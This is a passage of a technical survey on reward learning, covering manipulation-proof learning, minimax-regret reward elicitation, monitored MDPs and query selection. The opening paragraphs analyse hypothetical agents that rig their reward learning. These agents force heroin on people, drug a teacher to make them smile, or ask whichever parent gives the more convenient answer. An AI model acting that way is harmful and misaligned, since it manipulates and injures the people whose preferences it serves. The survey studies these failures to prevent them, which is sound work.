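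Shah's argument holds for a single coherent Bayesian. An agent that is already sure of the answer has already updated on it, so obtaining the answer cannot move its belief further. But Armstrong shows in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that this protects people less than it seems to. An agent that assumes people know their own reward function must find one that explains why they refuse heroin when asked but want it after being forced to take it. A compound reward function can explain both by rewarding the agent for withholding heroin if it asks first and for giving heroin if it forces the drug on them first. If the second part is easier to satisfy, the agent uses force, even though all its updates are proper. Shah agreed that a bad prior or update rule can cause such behaviour, but said he had claimed only that the agent would not rig its learning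 relative to its own prior.

The parents example has the same loophole. A single reward function over histories can give the banker's reward if the agent asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father. An agent certain of this reward function from the start has nothing to learn, so its learning process is trivially uninfluenceable, but it still accepts the penalty and asks its mother. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose fixed reward is the amount its teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence which reward function it has, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Uninfluenceability therefore rules out only one route to manipulation, and the prior has to rule out the others.

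#### How much a wrong model matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small biases in behaviour can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large if an adversary chooses them. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model is worthwhile. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person was Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference far more than the person's irrationality did when the agent knew its form. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a second reward was out of sight. The agent inferred that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the other.

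The agent can't separate the person's biases from their reward using observed behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. For example, if the agent thinks its mother is equally likely to always name the right career or always name the wrong one, its belief about which career is right stays at 0.5 however often it asks her. The agent therefore needs an outside assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) investigates two: that the agent first sees the person act in tasks whose rewards it knows, or that the person is close to optimal.

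There may also be no fixed reward function to learn. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* argues that people's preferences about long-term outcomes probably do not exist in enough detail at the start, and take shape only through reflection. Armstrong gives the example of someone who dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an agent argue for the strawberries but not force heroin on anyone, and a posterior over fixed rewards does not contain that distinction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round and measures the joint regret of the person and the assistant. It also proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in an adaptive version of the problem.

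## Choosing which rewards to observe without a prior

An exact posterior is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the person used to compute it, and a designer may have no sound basis for either. Some methods therefore use other information, such as limits on each reward, counts of past visits, trial runs of finished policies, or the agent's recent progress. They mostly lose the ability to compare the benefit of a query with its cost.

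### Limiting the worst-case regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, keep only a lower and an upper bound on each reward. Their agent knows the transitions and judges a policy π by its maximum regret,

MR(π) = max [V\*(R) − V(π, R)],

where the maximum is over all reward functions R within the bounds. V(π, R) is the policy's return under R, and V\*(R) is the best return possible under R. The agent picks the policy with the lowest maximum regret, which is called the minimax regret. If it is 2, no other policy can do better by more than 2, as long as the bounds are right.

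Suppose a left route gives a return between 3 and 10 and a right route gives between 4 and 5. Going left can lose at most 2 relative to going right, when left gives 3 and right gives 5. Going right can lose up to 6, when left gives 10 and right gives 4. An agent can reduce the maximum expected loss to 1.5 by going left with probability 0.75. Most earlier work on robust planning used a different criterion, maximin, which compares only the lowest possible returns. A maximin agent would go right, because the lowest return is 4 on the right and 3 on the left.

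To narrow the bounds, the agent asks whether r(s, a) ≥ b, where b is the midpoint of the current interval. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so the agent can rephrase the question as a gamble. If the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0, a person who prefers some outcome to a 65% chance of the best and a 35% chance of the worst values it at more than 6.5.

In the example, the agent should ask whether the left route gives at least 6.5. If it does, the left route is always better and the minimax regret falls to 0. If not, the regret falls to 1.11. Asking whether the right route gives at least 4.5 would leave the regret at 1.47 or 1.2, depending on the answer.

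Testing every question this way would take too much computation, so Regan and Boutilier consider only the chosen policy and the rival policy that could beat it by the most. For each reward, they multiply the width of its interval by the larger of the two policies' expected visits. The agent asks about the reward with the highest product.

Under this rule, the agent skips rewards that neither policy collects, but it may still ask about unavoidable ones. If both routes start with a corridor step worth between 0 and 10, that step scores 10 and the left route scores at most 7, so the agent asks about the corridor even though the answer cannot change the regret. Using the difference between the two policies' visits would avoid this.

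The shortcut still worked well in experiments. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The intervals still had 68% of their original total width, because most rewards did not matter. In a second problem, allocating computing resources to two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. Questions chosen with the maximin policy covered 68% of them and reduced regret more slowly.

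#### What a prior would add

Suppose the agent in the two-route example treats all values within the bounds as equally likely. Left then averages 6.5 and right 4.5, so a Bayesian agent always goes left, with an expected regret of 0.17. The minimax mixture has an expected regret of 0.67 under the same prior. Even perfect information would raise the Bayesian agent's expected return by at most 0.17 per episode, so it shouldn't query with one episode left if a query subtracts 0.5 from the return. The worst-case regret of 1.5 isn't enough to determine this. But if left gives 3 and right gives 5, the Bayesian agent loses 2 per episode and the minimax agent loses 1.5.

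A prior with a model of errors would also make the agent less vulnerable to wrong answers. One mistaken "no" to the question about 6.5 can permanently exclude the true reward, whereas a Bayesian agent that allows for errors would only lower that reward's probability. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

They also argue that minimax decisions are often easier to compute than Bayesian ones, but the opposite is true of choosing a policy here. A Bayesian agent that knows the transitions only has to solve one ordinary planning problem, while minimizing the maximum regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

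#### The cost of computing minimax regret

The exact algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, then searches within the bounds for the reward function that gives that policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The second step uses a yes/no variable for every state-action pair. For the server problem, Regan and Boutilier used an approximation that took under 3 seconds but can underestimate the regret. On small random problems, its average error was well under 10%.

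*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) speeds up the search by listing in advance every policy that is optimal for some reward function within the bounds, since only these policies can serve as the rival. The length of the list depends mainly on the number of unknown reward parameters, as these averages for problems with 64 states show.

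| Reward parameters | Policies on the list | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies is often sufficient. With 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, but the agent needs to do this only once, and each later calculation took under 0.4 seconds.

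Each answer also rules out some policies. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier remove these from the agent's list while the person is thinking about the next question, and add more useful ones. They tested this on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, where a caregiver's answers determine 12 reward parameters. Starting with a list of less than 5% of the relevant policies, the agent found the optimal policy after about 60 yes/no questions. With a fixed list, the guaranteed regret stopped falling at about 18% of its initial value.

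Twelve parameters were enough because the reward was a sum of a few terms, such as one for delay and one for the intrusiveness of a prompt. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops rules for choosing questions about such rewards.

### When a second process hides the rewards

Regan and Boutilier's agent can ask about any reward at any time, whereas an agent in a monitored MDP has to reach a situation where the reward is visible. A second process, the monitor, has its own states, actions and rewards, and determines whether the agent sees the reward from the environment. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can always ask to see the reward and receives a monitor reward of −c each time it does. Other monitors require the agent to find an available expert or switch on a sensor.

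Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has pushed a button, and pushing the button reduces its reward. As in active reinforcement learning, an optimistic agent never accepts a loss to observe a reward, so it keeps valuing both coins equally and always takes the nearer one.

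Their solution is to choose where to explore without considering rewards at all:

1. Find the state-action pair with the fewest visits, counting the monitor's states and actions as well as the environment's.
2. Divide log t by that number of visits, where t is the number of steps so far.
3. If the result is above a threshold, go to that pair. Otherwise take the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

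To learn how to reach each target pair, the agent learns a separate set of values for that pair, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent can always see this artificial reward. The method needs a lot of memory, because 500 pairs require 500 × 500 = 250,000 values.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually visits every pair as often as it needs to and spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. It therefore converges to an optimal policy, provided that it can reach every pair from every other and can see every reward in some state of the monitor. The expected share of time spent exploring after t steps is below

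|S||A| D (log t / b + 1) / t,

where |S||A| is the number of pairs, D is the longest average time to reach a target and b is the threshold. With 100 pairs, D = 10 and b = 1, the bound is above 1 after 10,000 steps, so it guarantees nothing. After 100,000 steps it is 13%, and after a million it is 1.5%.

The experiments covered several small environments, each tested with five monitors and also with fully visible rewards, with 100 runs per combination. Parisi and colleagues' method was the only one to learn the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every monitor. Optimism was best when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible. Hiding half of the nonzero rewards at random was enough to make optimism settle on worse policies.

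These results measure the policy the agent has learned, without subtracting a penalty for the queries it made while learning. Active reinforcement learning subtracts that penalty, so this exploration rule would be wasteful there. In Late Fork, the agent would query the corridor as often as the fork, and it would never stop querying, because log t keeps growing. With a prior and a known horizon, the agent could skip the corridor and stop once further queries were not worth the penalty.

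Parisi and colleagues object that posterior sampling depends heavily on its prior, that exact posteriors can be intractable even for small tasks, and that posterior sampling may never take actions that reveal rewards but lower the agent's return. The objection about unobserved rewards does not apply to an agent that plans over its beliefs, although such planning takes a lot of computation. Intractability matters less in small environments like those in the tests, where independent beliefs are easy to update.

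#### Rewards that stay hidden

If some rewards can never be observed, the agent cannot be sure of finding the optimal policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* instead defines the goal as the policy that would be optimal if every unobservable reward had the lowest possible value. In the paper's example, an agent can go up to some gold or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but it can never see what lies to the left, so it should go up.

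A pessimistic agent might give up too early on rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore has two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, it assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen and is optimistic about its other estimates. In "observe" episodes, it looks for unseen rewards. If it has tried an action n times without seeing the reward, the bonus for trying again includes the highest plausible chance of seeing the reward next time, which is 1 − exp(−k/n) for a constant k. With k = 3, this chance is 0.95 after one attempt, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after 100.

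With high probability, the agent falls more than ε short of its goal on a limited number of steps, of order

|S||A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

ignoring logarithms. H is the maximum episode length and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If a reward is visible 5% of the time, the agent has a 5% chance of missing it 60 times in a row, so it can't conclude quickly that the reward is hidden for good. The other terms make the bound far too large to be a practical guide. At the discount factor used in the experiments, 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by 10 billion.

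The algorithm did better than Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five, although the researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment. On a grid where a monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, it still learned to avoid the states whose rewards stay hidden. Giving it a model of the monitor in advance reduced the number of steps it needed by about 30%.

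The maximin rule assumes the worst about hidden rewards, which Regan and Boutilier consider too conservative. Suppose the gold is worth 5, the treasure 10 and the snake −10. Under minimax regret, the agent would go left a quarter of the time. A Bayesian agent would go left if it thought the treasure had a probability above 0.75. But no observation of the left side could correct that belief, so the decision would depend entirely on how good the prior was.

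With a prior that links rewards, an agent could estimate hidden rewards from visible ones. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies generalisation through function approximation instead. It calls a problem hopeless if no reward is ever visible. In that case, assuming the worst gives every policy the same return from the environment, so the agent would need a prior to prefer one policy over another.

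### Labelling part of a stored dataset

An agent that learns from stored data can see a reward without travelling to it. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) starts with a dataset of states and actions without rewards. The designer can choose B of the |S| states to label, and the agent then sees the reward for every sample from those states. It fills in the other rewards with 0 or the lowest possible reward and learns a policy by Q-learning.

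Finding the best B states by brute force requires training and testing a policy for every set of B states. With 50 states and B = 25, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ sets. At 2,000 tests a minute, testing them all would take about 120,000 years, though Chaudhari and colleagues estimate a million.

Greedy selection adds one state at a time, always choosing the one that improves the policy most. This takes at most B × |S| tests, or 1,250 here. The exact number is 950, because each state added leaves one fewer to test, and running them would take about half a minute. Greedy selection came close to the best possible set on the small test problems. Like one-step value of information, it can in principle fail when two labels are useful only together.

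But each test reveals a policy's true return, which is itself feedback about the rewards. If rewards depend only on the state and the agent knows how often each policy visits each state, the returns of 50 sufficiently different policies determine all 50 rewards. Greedy selection therefore reduces the effort of collecting feedback only if tests are easy to run or the chosen set can be reused. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the sets transferred to data collected by other policies in the same environment.

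The alternative is to choose which states to label using simple rules that need no tests. Visitation sampling favours states that are common in the data, and one version updates the visit frequencies as the learned policy changes. Guided sampling starts the same way, then shifts towards choosing states that lead to the highest-valued state found so far. The table shows average returns on four small problems with half the states labelled.

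| Problem | Guided | Visitation | Visitation, updated | Uniform | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 16.1 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −133 | −166 | −87 | −1,236 | −75 |
| TwoRooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

No selection rule is best in every environment. TwoRooms has a bottleneck that rarely appears in the data, so choosing states uniformly works better than choosing them by how often they appear. In CliffWalk, uniform choice does very badly, probably because it leaves too many dangerous states unlabelled. If the agent assumes a reward of 0 for an unlabelled cliff edge, it treats stepping off as harmless.

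The best sets all included states on optimal paths, often starting with the goal. Where transitions were random, they included nearby states from which the agent could get back to a good path. They also included traps and other penalties early on, so that the agent learned to avoid them.

With a prior, the agent could fill in each missing reward with its posterior mean instead of 0, and if the prior linked neighbouring states, one label would improve the estimates for several states. The agent could also estimate how useful a label would be before requesting it, without testing policies on the true rewards. But the designer would need a believable model of the rewards, and the agent would have to solve many planning problems to compare labels.

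### Asking for help when progress stops

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's progress to decide when it should ask a person for help. Their method, SPARQ, tracks a measure such as the average return or the distance to the goal. The agent asks when this measure gets clearly worse or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided it has queries left and has waited long enough since the last one. The person responds with an action, which the agent takes in place of its own, so this feedback is closer to a demonstration than to an observed reward.

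Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. After 50,000 training steps, the results were:

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Queries per success | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ made half as many queries as an agent that always asked, but an agent that asked at random did just as well as SPARQ with slightly fewer queries. The researchers say that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They expect SPARQ to have an advantage on harder tasks, but they did not test any. Always asking gave the highest return at the query cost they used, 0.05.

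Progress is easy to measure in a system with continuous movements, where keeping a posterior over rewards would be difficult. But a lack of progress can mean either that the agent is stuck or that its policy is already optimal. SPARQ still made some queries after it had learned the task, and its developers suggest adding a rule that stops queries once the success rate is high enough. That rule would also stop queries for an agent that always succeeds but takes a needlessly slow route. A posterior could show how much more return the agent might gain.
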